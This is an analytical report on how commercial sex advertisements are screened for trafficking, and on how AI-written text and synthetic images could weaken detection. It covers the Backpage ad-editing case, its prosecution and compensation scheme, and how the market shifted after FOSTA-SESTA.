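# AI-written commercial sex advertisements and the detection of trafficking

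## What sex trafficking advertisements are and how sites check them

A commercial sex advertisement is an online notice offering sexual services for payment. Many appear on adult services websites, and others on general classified sites and social media. Some of the people advertised are adults working for themselves, while others are trafficking victims being sold by the person who posted the ad. Both kinds of ad appear together, in the same format and often in similar words. Site staff and police try to tell them apart using the text, contact details and photographs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone placing an ad has had cheap access to software that writes fluent text, and image models can now produce realistic pictures of people who do not exist.

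Researchers collected 62,900 ads for women from 12 websites in January 2026 for the UK Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's report *Behind the Profile* (2026). The sites drew about 41.7 million visits worldwide in a month. One person may appear in several ads, so the number of ads is not a count of people. An ad alone is also not evidence of a crime, at least in England and Wales, where buying and selling consensual sex is legal (Sanders and Keighley, *The role of adult service websites in addressing modern slavery*, 2023). Moderators therefore have to look for other signs, which depend on how trafficking is defined.

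### The legal definition

The internationally agreed definition stands in Article 3 of the United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), usually known as the Palermo Protocol. It has three elements:

- The act is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person.
- The means is how the trafficker gets control: threats or force, other coercion, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who already controls the person.
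- The purpose is exploitation, which covers at least the prostitution of others and other sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery and similar practices, servitude and the removal of organs.

A case with an adult victim requires all three elements. The victim does not have to cross a border or travel at all, because harbouring someone is enough for the act. If the trafficker used one of the listed means, the victim's consent to the exploitation is legally irrelevant.

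When the victim is under eighteen, the act and the purpose are enough to establish trafficking. Lawyers usually reason that a child cannot meaningfully agree to exploitation, so a prosecutor should not have to prove that somebody overcame the child's will.

Suppose a man puts a twenty-year-old woman in a rented flat, posts an ad for her, and keeps the money by threatening her family. That is trafficking because he harbours her, by threats, to exploit her prostitution. Without the threat or any of the other listed means, the second element is missing, although he may still commit a different offence. The law of England and Wales, for example, separately prohibits controlling prostitution for gain. If she is seventeen, it is trafficking with or without the threat. The ad could have the same wording in all three cases.

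Screening for children therefore mostly means establishing age, and a document or photograph gives at least some information about that. To screen for trafficked adults, sites have to look for coercion, which happens outside the advertisement.

### What an ad contains and who writes it

Most sites collect an ad through a form. The advertiser enters a working name, age, town, physical description, list of services, prices and phone number, uploads photographs, and writes a short free-text introduction. The introduction is the only real prose in the ad and the part a language model would most obviously write.

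In an independent ad, the person advertised writes the profile, answers the messages and takes the money herself. Under third-party control, someone else does at least one of those things. That person may be a trafficker, a violent partner, an agency that takes a commission, or a friend with better English. A scammer may have no connection with the person pictured. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner reports that people copy ads from one site and repost them on another without the individual's knowledge.

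Third-party control is thus a wider category than trafficking, and British officials disagree about how strongly it suggests trafficking. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, says in guidance quoted by the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner that advertising by a third party can be a safety measure for some consenting adults, such as those whose first language is not English or who lack the technical skill to post an ad. The third party can also vet clients. The Commissioner objects that posting on behalf of a woman who speaks no English is a recognised marker of trafficking, and that someone who does not control her own ad may not know which acts it offers. Both situations occur, and a moderator cannot tell from the ad which one applies.

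The text of an ad need not show coercion. It is written for a buyer, so it describes a person and a price and leaves out how the person came to be there. A controller has good reason to write in the voice of someone working freely, and survivors have described profiles that a controller set up without their knowledge. The Commissioner also quotes Ofcom's concession that sites are likely to find it difficult to distinguish an ad for someone under another person's control from one by an independent worker.

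Sites have to rely on indicators, which are features of an ad that make trafficking more likely without proving it. A well-known example is the same phone number appearing in ads for several different women. One person may control them all, or they may be friends who share a flat and a phone. Vivastreet, a classified site with sections for sexual services, accepts in a submission to Ofcom that nobody can conclusively determine from indicators alone whether exploitation is present. The company still screens for them to decide which ads to examine more closely.

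### The sequence of checks

Few sites run the full range of checks, from checking the account to referring ads to the police. Sanders and Keighley interviewed 30 police officers, 13 practitioners and 5 people working for the sites, and separately examined 17 of the more popular sites in the UK. Very few of the 17 had safeguarding and support measures, and five let visitors in without first showing them a notice of terms. Vivastreet describes a much fuller process. It says it screens every ad for prohibited terms and risk factors before publication, human moderators review ads afterwards, and staff refer suspicious ones to a national policing team. This description comes from the company's own submission, which also asked for tougher duties on its competitors.

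The first check is on the account. A site may ask for an identity document, proof of age and a traceable form of payment. These show whose document it is and who is paying. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner found that some sites require documents before an ad goes live, some only when the advertiser withdraws earnings, and some accept whatever the advertiser declares. Under the last arrangement, the account holder may not be the person in the photographs. Even a strict check can miss coercion, because a woman can show her own passport while the man who controls her stands next to her. Sanders and Keighley therefore recommend that the site contact the worker before publishing the ad, partly to make sure that nobody else holds her phone or runs her ad.

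Refusing an identity check is weak evidence of trafficking, because the checks also put off people who have nothing to do with it. When Vivastreet introduced them for certain groups, users often tried to get around them to avoid giving personal details. The company attributes this to stigma and to fear of exposure, which can lead to a sex worker losing her bank account or a later job.

Sites next check the text with a word filter, which blocks or holds an ad that contains a term on a list of banned terms. The filter only matches strings of characters, so advertisers respond with coded language, meaning words, symbols or spellings that buyers understand but that are not on the list. The site then has to revise its list.

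A classifier is software that gives an ad a score or a label, such as high or low trafficking risk. Its developers train it on ads that have already been labelled, and it learns which combinations of features were common among the suspicious ones. The score measures how closely a new ad resembles those earlier examples. If the original labels were wrong, or if advertisers have since changed how they write, the score will be inaccurate, and the site may not notice. Related software compares ads with each other. Near-duplicate matching finds ads whose text is almost the same, and authorship attribution looks for shared writing habits. Either method can suggest that one operator runs several accounts, but neither can show whether that operator is a trafficker or an agency, or rule out that one advertiser simply copied another's ad.

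Sites check photographs differently. Software reduces each picture to a short numerical fingerprint and compares it with those of a stored collection, which may hold known abuse images, stock photographs or pictures from other accounts on the site. Fingerprints designed for this purpose are similar for similar pictures, so a resized copy still matches. The method can show that a picture has appeared before, but it gives no information about a picture that is new to the collection.

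Human moderators can consider an ad alongside the account's history, payment record and earlier complaints, and can recognise an innocent explanation that a filter would miss. But they work from the site's records, which don't include conversations on the outside messaging apps that many sites steer buyers and advertisers towards. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner adds that visible moderation on many sites seems to concern the quality of the ads more than harm, with complaint forms designed for buyers who suspect a fake.

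When a moderator is worried enough about an ad, they usually remove it. This protects the site, but it doesn't get help to the person in the ad, and whoever posted it can advertise on another site.

A report to the police is the only step that leads outside the website, so it is the only one likely to establish the means that the Palermo definition requires for an adult. Officers can interview people, visit an address and trace money. They can also ask the site for records the public never sees. In one investigation that police described to Sanders and Keighley, an inquiry to a site linked more than 20 ads to a single handler, who had paid £33,000 for advertising in three months. The strongest part of the Commissioner's reply to Ofcom is that even if an ad's text is ambiguous, the site also holds bank details and posting patterns. However, police told Sanders and Keighley that most sites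 do not engage when officers approach them.

### Measuring whether a check works

Three terms describe how well these checks perform. A false positive is an ad that a check wrongly flags as trafficking. Precision is the share of flagged ads that are trafficking ads. Recall is the share of all trafficking ads that the check flags.

Suppose a site carries 60 trafficking ads, and its software flags 100 ads, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 30 per cent, because the other 70 flagged ads are false positives. Recall is 50 per cent, because the software caught 30 of the 60 trafficking ads. If the site lowers the score at which the software flags an ad, it will usually catch more trafficking but also flag more people who have nothing to do with it.

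In practice, nobody has that list of 60. Measuring precision requires following up on every flagged ad, and precision depends heavily on how rare trafficking is among ads in general. Recall is even harder to measure because it requires knowing about the trafficking ads that no one noticed.

A sex worker whose ad is removed because of a false positive can lose both income and a way of screening clients. National Ugly Mugs, a British charity that works on sex workers' safety, says in *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety* that online advertising is now central to how many sex workers stay independent and manage risk. Even a check with tolerable overall precision can make most of its mistakes about one group. The Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women, an anti-trafficking organisation, objected to regulatory guidance that listed immigration status as a risk factor, arguing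 that it would lead to excessive profiling and censorship of migrant sex workers.

### What generated text and pictures could change

A generated ad is one whose text a language model wrote or reworded. A synthetic image is a picture that an image model made or substantially altered. Generated ads and synthetic images could affect three things the checks rely on.

Some screening treats the quality and tone of an ad's wording as a signal of trafficking. A language model writes the same fluent prose for a trafficker, an agency and a woman working alone in her second language, so this signal would weaken. One benefit is that someone who once needed a third party to write her ad in English may now be able to do it herself, so one innocent reason for third-party control would become less common.

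AI writing could also make it harder to tell who wrote an ad. Methods that link ads to one operator depend on that operator's habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing, or on reused text. If a model rewrites every ad, those habits may disappear. Unrelated people who use the same chatbot for the same purpose may also produce ads that look as if one person wrote them.

Matching software cannot trace a newly generated picture to an earlier copy, because none exists. Such a picture is also poor evidence that the person exists or is over eighteen, and for a child, age determines whether the case is trafficking. But an independent worker who wants to hide her face has a good reason to alter her pictures. Using AI to write an ad does not change the phone numbers, payments or account records connected to it.

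It is hard to say how far any of this has happened. OSCE's *New Frontiers* (2024), a policy brief from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Bali Process, an Asia-Pacific forum on smuggling and trafficking, found very little research on how traffickers use generative AI. Its warning that generated ads and images could make it harder to tell traffickers' ads from those of consenting adults is a forecast. The introduction to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) lists child abuse material, terrorism, fraud, foreign interference and instructions for obtaining firearms as examples of generative AI's risks, but not trafficking ads. Neither document rules out that traffickers were already using these tools. Traffickers have no reason to disclose that they use them, and a well-written ad does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

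Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind shows something different. Court and company records document how people edited ads before language models existed. Market counts give the number and location of ads but don't identify who is behind them. Moderators and survivors can describe what they saw, and comparisons with known cases test whether the indicators are associated with trafficking. Software experiments measure detection under conditions the researchers chose. AI companies' threat reports cover only the misuse the companies caught. Audits of models and platforms show what a tool will do on request, but not what traffickers have asked it to do.

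## What the Backpage records show about edited ads

Websites were altering the wording of commercial sex ads long before language models could. The best-documented case is Backpage, an American classified site with a large adult section. The Justice Department's *Backpage Principals Convicted of $500M Prostitution Promotion Scheme* describes it as the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads from September 2010, when its competitor Craigslist shut its own adult section, until the government seized Backpage in April 2018.

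Backpage's moderation practices became public because senators went to court for the company's documents. Backpage defied a subpoena and did not attend a hearing in November 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena, and in August 2016 a federal court ordered the company to comply. Senate staff released a report on 9 January 2017 that drew on more than a million pages, according to Good Morning America. Senators presented the report the next day at a hearing, the record of which was published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking* (2017).

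The two senators who led the inquiry, Rob Portman and Claire McCaskill, were openly hostile to Backpage and chose which emails to quote. The emails are still good evidence because managers wrote them for their own staff and probably didn't expect outsiders to read them. There is much less evidence from the company's side, and its executives declined to answer questions at the hearing, leaving without explaining the policy.

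### From editing by hand to automatic deletion

Portman told the hearing that Backpage executives apparently began in 2006 to have moderators edit adult ads so that their real nature was less obvious. In October 2010, a month after Craigslist closed its adult section, the executives made this a formal process, done partly by hand and partly by software that Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, personally ordered. The software searched each incoming ad for hundreds of listed words, deleted any matches, and let the rest of the ad go live.

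Some of the listed words suggested that the person advertised was a child or teenager, by naming an age group or alluding to school or inexperience. Others referred to rape or to public alerts for missing children. Scores more suggested only prostitution. The company also removed images that suggested something illegal.

By late 2010, Backpage estimated that it was editing 70 to 80 per cent of the ads in the section, which the subcommittee put at well over half a million ads a year. Neither figure measures trafficking, because Backpage was editing too many ads to be singling out those of trafficked people, and many of the words it targeted were ones that an independent adult worker might also use.

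Backpage did refuse some ads. One supervisor told moderators by email to leave up ads for young-looking people unless the person was clearly a child, which implies that moderators deleted ads in which the person clearly was. The rules on explicit wording also seem to have become stricter. Reason, a libertarian magazine that has long defended the company, wrote in April 2024 that Backpage at first removed explicit terms and ran the rest of the ad, and later prohibited ads that contained them. Portman's last evidence of the deletion filter dates from April 2014, and he did not know whether the company still used it in 2017. The two accounts are compatible, but the date of the change remains uncertain.

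Rejecting ads from the start would have been simpler than editing them. Portman attributes Backpage's choice to money, and Ferrer wrote that he worried turning ads away would anger a lot of customers.

### What deletion does to the evidence

Suppose a man submitted an ad for a fifteen-year-old girl, and one word in it hinted at her age. Backpage's filter would delete the word and publish the rest, including the photographs and the phone number, so a buyer could still reach her. If the site rejected the ad instead, the man might guess why and try again with different wording, but staff would have a reason to look at his account. If the site held the ad and reported it, the police would get the original text.

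Anyone who looked at the ad after it was edited had less information. According to Portman, the filter ran before any moderator saw the text, so a moderator told to remove only ads for people who were clearly children had to decide without the clue, presumably from the pictures. Police who asked about a suspicious ad also lacked the clue, because the company had not kept the version the advertiser submitted.

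The loss also affects research, because anyone who copied ads from Backpage in those years copied the edited versions. Software trained on those copies learned from text that was missing many of the plainest warning words, and researchers can infer little from a word's absence about what advertisers originally wrote.

*Federal Backpage Indictment Shows SESTA Unnecessary, Contains Zero Sex Trafficking Charges* (2018), published by Techdirt, a technology blog critical of the prosecution, gives a more favourable reading of the same practice. It points out that moderation kept some illegal ads off the site, and that the ads that survived editing were probably lawful as texts, though it concedes that the acts behind them probably weren't. The concession matters more for detection, because editing the ads did not change the transactions behind them.

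### What moderators said about their instructions

One former moderator told the subcommittee that his colleagues were only going through the motions, "putting lipstick on a pig". Several former moderators said that certain employees had contacted women advertised on the site and paid for their services, which, if true, means those employees knew the ads were for commercial sex.

Managers discouraged staff from writing down what they knew. After a moderator apparently noted on an account that the user was a prostitute, Andrew Padilla, the chief operating officer, warned by email that such notes could get someone fired. Prosecutors could use an email like that as evidence of concealment. The warning also made moderation worse, because moderators could not safely record a suspicion in an account's history for the next person.

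Reports from outside the company met similar obstacles. McCaskill described internal documents under which staff would escalate a report of child exploitation only if the caller, or an immediate member of the caller's family, was at risk. A grandmother reporting her grandchild did not qualify. In February 2010 a detective told Backpage that a girl who had asked the site to take down her photographs was 17. Staff had answered her that they could not do so until enough people reported her as potentially underage. Good Morning America reported that the site's routine age check consisted of a single click.

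There is less evidence on how advertisers adapted. McCaskill said that Backpage coached traffickers and pimps in how to clean up their ads. If so, some of the adaptation came from the site itself. KSL's *Indictment levels new charges against Backpage.com officials* reports that, according to federal prosecutors, an internet safety firm warned the company in April 2011 that pimps used an innocent-sounding phrase as code when they moved children to unfamiliar places. Backpage allegedly went on allowing the phrase for seven years.

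That is a prosecutor's allegation, and a lawyer for Michael Lacey, one of the owners, replied that his client was confident he had broken no law. The allegation still illustrates a difficulty with any list of banned words. The phrase also has an ordinary meaning, so a ban would probably have caught many advertisers who meant it literally.

### The company's defence

Backpage presented itself as a "critical ally" against trafficking and said it led the industry in screening ads. Its general counsel, Elizabeth McDougall, described moderation as the key tool for ending trafficking on the web. The company did cooperate in some ways. It answered police subpoenas, and Techdirt notes that it referred many ads to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation reports but held others back to avoid looking like a hub for such ads.

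Judge Diane Humetewa, who presided over the later criminal trial, called Backpage's cooperation with subpoenas a "facade" that helped it go on facilitating prostitution, according to Reason. The magazine objects that the court was using help to the police as evidence against the people who gave it. This is a fair policy concern, because a site that expects its help to count against it has less reason to help. But the emails suggest that Backpage both answered subpoenas about particular ads and deleted words that would have prompted more subpoenas.

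Reason also defends the editing. It argues that Backpage was working out its rules by trial and error, as every large site with user-written content did in the 2000s and 2010s, and that criminal law is the wrong response to moderation mistakes. The later move to outright bans fits that account, but Ferrer's concern about losing customers and Padilla's warning about notes suggest that managers understood the problem and had other priorities.

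Backpage's main legal defence rested on free speech and on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops US courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The law also lets a site remove objectionable material without losing that protection. The defence worked well in civil cases. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a suit by three women who said traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors.

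Section 230 does not block enforcement of federal criminal law, however, so it was far less useful to the defendants once federal prosecutors brought charges. They asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona to dismiss the indictment, and several outside groups filed briefs, but the judge let the case continue. Konnath (2023), in *Ex-Backpage Execs Still Can't Duck Prostitution Ad Charges*, reported that the court refused again that June because the indictment's allegations were sufficient. Such rulings assume the allegations are true and decide whether the alleged conduct would be a crime.

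### Charges, verdicts and appeals

The government seized Backpage on 6 April 2018 and arrested seven people the same day, on an indictment that the Justice Department said had 93 counts. In the department's announcement, a federal prosecutor said that the site had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from prostitution and sex trafficking, and that its victims included many thousands of women and children. But the charges were for facilitating prostitution and laundering the proceeds, and none was for sex trafficking, as Techdirt's title emphasises. Techdirt took this as proof that prosecutors had never needed FOSTA-SESTA, which Congress had just passed. In July a grand jury enlarged the indictment to 100 counts.

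Ferrer and several Backpage companies pleaded guilty that April, and his plea agreement required him to help hand over corporate assets and domain names. Dan Hyer, the sales and marketing director, pleaded guilty in August to conspiring to facilitate prostitution.

The other six fought the case. A first trial in 2021 ended in a mistrial because prosecutors and their witnesses had dwelt too heavily on child sex trafficking, which was not among the charges. James Larkin, a co-owner, died on 31 July 2023, shortly before the second trial. That one began on 29 August and lasted about three months, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, and in November the jury returned mixed verdicts:

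- Scott Spear and John Brunst, both former owners, were guilty of conspiring to facilitate prostitution and of money laundering.
- Lacey was guilty on a single count of international money laundering, and the jury could not agree on most of the others against him.
- Padilla and Joye Vaught, who had helped to supervise moderation, were not guilty on any charge, as the Justice Department acknowledged.

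The jury acquitted Padilla, who wrote the warning about notes, and Vaught. Both were much closer to the daily handling of ads than the owners were. The acquittals mean only that the jury had a reasonable doubt about their guilt, but the verdict still cannot be cited as a finding that editing ads was itself a crime.

In April 2024 Humetewa cited a lack of evidence in throwing out some of the remaining counts against each of the three convicted men. That August she sentenced Spear and Brunst to ten years in prison and Lacey to five. The Justice Department's *US v. Backpage* records that Hyer was sentenced to time served in September 2025.

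Lacey, Spear and Brunst have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Spear's lawyers, in Cohen Williams' *CW prepares to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025), say that he never saw the ads in question or knew they existed, and that the government convicted him for aiding crimes committed by a handful of customers. That is an advocate's summary, but it raises a hard question about how much an executive must know about an individual ad before he is criminally liable for it. The Senate's evidence about company-wide editing concerns what managers knew about the adult section as a whole, not about individual ads.

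Five free-speech and civil-liberties organisations supported the appeal in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2025). The Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason, and Floor64, the company behind Techdirt, both signed the brief, so it is not fully independent of the press criticism already described. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

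### Money for victims

Nobody at Backpage faced a trafficking charge, but the money the government took from the company is meant for trafficking victims. Victims can ask for a share through a legal process called remission. *An Overview*, from the crime victims' law institute NCVLI, explains that remission follows forfeiture, in which the government takes property connected to a crime. KTVU's *DOJ sets up compensation fund for Backpage sex trafficking victims* puts the forfeited assets at more than $200 million.

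The Backpage compensation scheme opened on 31 July 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Compensation Process for Victims Trafficked Through Backpage.com* describes it as the largest remission process so far for victims of human trafficking. It covers people whom traffickers advertised on Backpage between January 2004 and the site's seizure, or on a successor site, CityXGuide, between April 2018 and June 2020. They can claim for financial losses caused by the trafficking, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Compensation Is Available for Victims Trafficked Through Backpage.com and CityXGuide.com*.

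Officials moved the original deadline of 2 February 2026 to 31 March. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children set up a network to find free lawyers for claimants, which it announced in *Backpage and CityXGuide Trafficking Survivors* (2025). The government does not seem to have published how many claims it has approved. That number would be useful because each approved claim should connect a real victim to advertising on a named site. It would still undercount victims, since some will not have heard of the scheme and others will not want to revisit what happened to them.

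### How much trafficking there was

The legal records are good evidence of what people at Backpage did and intended. The emails contain the instructions, and the guilty pleas and verdicts establish that some of those in charge knowingly promoted prostitution for profit. The records do not show what share of Backpage's ads involved trafficking. Prosecutors did not need that figure to prove their charges, and Backpage was unlikely to have produced it, since it discouraged its moderators from recording even prostitution.

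The statistics that senators quoted at the hearing don't show what share of the people advertised on Backpage were victims either. Shared Hope International, an anti-trafficking organisation, had reported that 80 to 100 per cent of the child victims seen by some service providers had been sold on the site. If traffickers in a city controlled 20 of the 2,000 people advertised on Backpage and advertised no one elsewhere, every victim in that city would have been on the site, but victims would be only 1 per cent of the people advertised there.

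Portman also said that NCMEC connected Backpage with nearly three-quarters of the public's reports of suspected child sex trafficking. He had just cited an industry estimate that the site took about 80 per cent of spending on online commercial sex advertising in the United States. Backpage's share of the reports therefore seems to reflect its size rather than a worse record than its competitors'. The comparison is rough, because spending and reports measure different things, but the reports alone cannot show that trafficking was unusually concentrated on Backpage.

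The evidence for individual trafficking cases is stronger. McCaskill described a married couple who sold a 15-year-old girl through the site, along with other girls, over six weeks in 2015. The husband received a life sentence and the wife 20 years in prison. By McCaskill's account, the girl sought help by walking into a hospital emergency room in St. Louis, and McCaskill did not credit any check on the ads with helping her.

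### Deleting words and rewriting ads

A language model that rewords an ad can, like Backpage's filter, remove any clues to age or control while leaving the offer intact. Backpage was doing this to most of its adult ads by 2010, so even before chatbots, many ads were not published in the advertiser's own words. A study that compares generated ads with old Backpage ads is therefore comparing two kinds of altered text.

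The comparison holds only partly, because deletion leaves the rest of the ad in the advertiser's own style, whereas a model can replace every sentence. A model can also add fluent, friendly detail about a person who had no part in writing the ad, which a deletion filter cannot do.

Intent is also harder to infer from a chatbot's edits. Backpage's managers listed incriminating words and had them removed from ads before publication, which is fairly direct evidence that they knew what the words meant. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an ad may want to hide a child's age, or may just want better English.

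The records would also be in different places. Backpage edited ads after receiving them, so one company held the filter, the word list and the emails about both, and a single court order was enough to obtain them. An advertiser who uses a model does so before submitting the ad. The site can then truthfully tell police that it published what it was given, and any earlier wording is with the AI company or on the advertiser's computer, if either kept it. If the model wrote the ad from a few facts about the person, no earlier wording exists.

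## Where the advertising went after 2018

American advertisers lost their two largest sites for commercial sex ads within two weeks in the spring of 2018. Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, which courts usually call FOSTA, on 21 March. On 23 March, Craigslist took down its personal ads, which had carried most of its commercial sex advertising since it closed its adult section. The government seized Backpage on 6 April, and President Trump signed the law on 11 April.

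### What the law changed

Until 2018, section 230 blocked most civil suits by victims against websites and most charges under state law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* (2023), judges of the federal appeals court in Washington describe four changes:

- Owning, managing or operating an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution became a federal crime. The maximum sentence is ten years. It rises to 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.
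- Federal law already punished anyone who knowingly benefited from participation in a trafficking venture. Congress defined participation as knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating the trafficking.
- State attorneys general gained the power to sue people who break the federal sex trafficking law.
- Section 230 stopped blocking civil suits and state criminal charges over conduct that breaks the federal trafficking law. It also stopped blocking state charges over conduct that amounts to the new prostitution offence.

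The new offence covers the prostitution of consenting adults as well as trafficking. A site that removed every trafficking ad could still face charges over the ads that remained if its owners intended to facilitate prostitution. Dropping the whole category was therefore safer for a cautious company than getting better at identifying the trafficking ads.

Craigslist named FOSTA-SESTA as its reason for closing its personal ads, so that closure can fairly be attributed to the law. Prosecutors seized Backpage under older laws, so its closure cannot be attributed to FOSTA-SESTA. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that the seizure and the law came too close together for anyone to trace later changes in the market to one or the other.

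### Ads and visits before and after

The most detailed study of the closures is *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022). It uses counts of ads on 14 popular sites from November 2017 to October 2018, covering 153 US cities with at least 100,000 people. The counts came from Marinus Analytics, a Carnegie Mellon University spinoff.

Both sites closed everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected city to compare against. The researchers instead compared cities where people had used the sites heavily with cities where people had used them lightly. If the closures caused a change, it should be larger in the heavy-use cities. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two kinds of city would have followed similar trends without the closures.

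By the seventh month, each ad lost from Backpage or Craigslist had led to about 0.73 extra ads on the other sites. The average over the whole period after the closures was lower, at about 0.41, because the move took time. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. Several sites also moved their registration abroad around the time of the closures.

In a 2021 version of the study, Zeng and colleagues report that traffic to the ten leading sites had recovered to about half its earlier level after one month and 64 per cent after six. No single site replaced Backpage, and the most popular remaining site had only 5 to 10 per cent of the page views that Backpage received at its peak.

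These figures show that much of the advertising moved quickly to other sites. It had not fully recovered when the data ended, but the ad count was still rising. The count may understate the recovery because it left out smaller sites, or overstate it because advertisers who had lost one dominant site may have begun posting the same ad on several. If 100 people each had one ad on Backpage, 73 later ads might come from 73 people or from about half as many posting twice.

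### Reported crime and prices

Zeng and colleagues used the same method to look for changes in crime and found no statistically significant effect. Their best estimates were a 2.5 per cent fall in reported sex trafficking cases, a 5.7 per cent rise in prostitution arrests, a 1.6 per cent fall in killings of women and a 2 per cent rise in reported rapes.

They describe these null results as precise, which is too strong for trafficking. The average city had about one reported case a month per million people, and the standard error is about six times the size of the estimate. A fall or a rise of a quarter would also fit the data. The number of reports also depends on police effort. A national FBI operation in October 2017 pushed the number of cases more than six standard deviations above its average, and the researchers had to leave that month out. The violence figures cover the whole population,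 so a serious rise in attacks on sex workers might barely affect them.

In *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, a critical commentary, law professor Goldman (2022) reads the study as finding essentially no benefit from the law. That goes further than the study does, because the researchers state in the 2021 version that they tested the two closures and did not evaluate the law's new criminal and civil remedies.

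The same team also found some evidence on the other side. In *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if minors became harder to sell online, prices for them should rise relative to prices for older people. They collected prices mainly from one site where buyers review the people they pay for sex, and found a relative rise of 7 to 17 per cent for the youngest group. These figures are provisional because the paper is a conference draft marked as not for citation.

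The price rise is suggestive, but the site had no age category below 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor from buyers' guesses about age. Higher prices among young adults could produce the same result. A larger review site had also blocked American users in April 2018, and if its users moved to the site in the study, the mix of people reviewed there may have changed. The draft also records that at least two advertising sites tightened their published terms on trafficking and minors within two months of the law's passage, but the terms do not show whether staff enforced them.

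### The market that replaced Backpage

Many operators moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe, according to GAO. Justice Department officials did not know whether the owners and staff had moved too, so a foreign-hosted site may still be run from the United States. Most ads stayed on the open web, because local buyers have to find them.

In November 2020 GAO staff sorted 27 platforms by type. Nineteen mainly sold advertising. Five were "hobby boards", where buyers review the people they have paid, and three were "sugar dating" sites, which arrange paid relationships in which sex may be expected. GAO chose the platforms as examples, so the proportions may not hold for the whole market.

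Hobby boards seem to have gained users partly because spam and scams increased on the advertising sites. The head of childsafe.ai, a software company that monitors the market, told GAO that the new operators may be unable to attract or afford technical staff who can screen ads as Backpage did. Buyers turned to reviews to check whether an ad was real. Those reviews also contain information about the advertised person that the ad's writer does not fully control.

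Sellers also found buyers through social media, dating apps and messaging apps. FBI documents from 2018 to 2020 describe growing use of these services in sex trafficking, and data on new federal prosecutions show that this use generally increased between 2014 and 2019. The increase began before the closures, so the closures cannot have caused all of it.

The widest count of sites comes from *Mapping the online landscape of risks of trafficking in human beings* (2023), published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which covers almost 2,900 websites with more than 3 million ads across 40 countries. The researchers looked for leading sites where traffickers could advertise victims, including escort and massage sites, general classifieds, and aggregators that collect ads from elsewhere. At the launch, OSCE's secretary general said that online platforms had become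 criminals' main infrastructure for advertising victims (OSCE, *On EU Anti-Trafficking Day*, 2023).

The mapping shows how many places an investigator might have to look. It can't show how much of the spread resulted from events in the United States, because it was the first of its kind, with no earlier count for comparison. Researchers also can't subtract a national figure from it, such as the 62,900 ads collected in the UK in 2026, when the dates and choice of sites differ.

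### Subpoenas, moderation and data

The FBI recorded in 2019 that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly after Backpage closed. Officials told GAO that agents had known the site well and that the company generally answered legal requests. This is important evidence for the critics because the FBI had wanted the site closed.

An American court can enforce a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify, against a company in the United States, but a foreign company may ignore it. Investigators then have to ask the other country's government for help, which Justice Department officials said can take months, if not years. By then a victim may be in another city under another name. Messaging apps add difficulties, including encryption, false identities and messages that delete themselves.

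Payments have also become harder to follow. GAO found that sites accepted combinations of cards, virtual currency, gift cards and bank transfers, sometimes through third parties. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions, but they have less information when a payment reaches the site through an intermediary.

The many operators also have no common standard of moderation. An advertiser rejected by one site can try another that screens for different words, and the second site's moderators will not know the advertiser was suspected unless the two sites share records. National rules on platform duties can reduce these differences only among sites that a regulator can reach.

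Researchers have to write separate collection software for each site, and their totals change when a site closes, blocks them or redesigns its pages. They also have to recognise the same ad on different sites. Near-duplicate matching can do this, but if an advertiser has a language model reword the ad for each site, the matching may count the copies as separate ads. The total would then rise even though no additional people are being advertised.

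### Prosecutions and safety

Supporters had said the law would give police tools to go after websites used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021). Federal prosecutors made little use of those tools at first. GAO identified at least 11 federal cases against platform operators between 2014 and 2020, in which prosecutors relied largely on racketeering and money laundering laws. By March 2021 they had charged the aggravated form of the new offence once, against the owner of CityXGuide. In an earlier case, the judge acquitted the defendant of the basic offence.

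Reason notes that five of the six platform prosecutions begun after the law passed did not use it. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and could not punish earlier conduct, and that charges under older laws had worked. Gretta Goodwin, who was responsible for the GAO report, told the online magazine Filter that after three years it might be too soon to call the law of little use.

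GAO also found only one claim for damages under the new offence, and a court dismissed the claim in March 2021. GAO's search did not cover every civil suit that the change to section 230 made possible. A count of cases also does not measure deterrence. Craigslist's decision shows that the law had a deterrent effect, but not whether that effect reduced trafficking.

Critics are also concerned about safety, because online advertising lets sex workers screen clients and work indoors. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research that found killings of women fell by 10 to 17 per cent after Craigslist opened its erotic services section. Tjaden and Makin (2022) caution that the best-known study of this kind covers only Craigslist, and that little is known about the long-term effects of online ads on sex workers' safety. Killings did not measurably rise after 2018, but this doesn't show whether online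 ads protect sex workers, since most of the advertising moved elsewhere.

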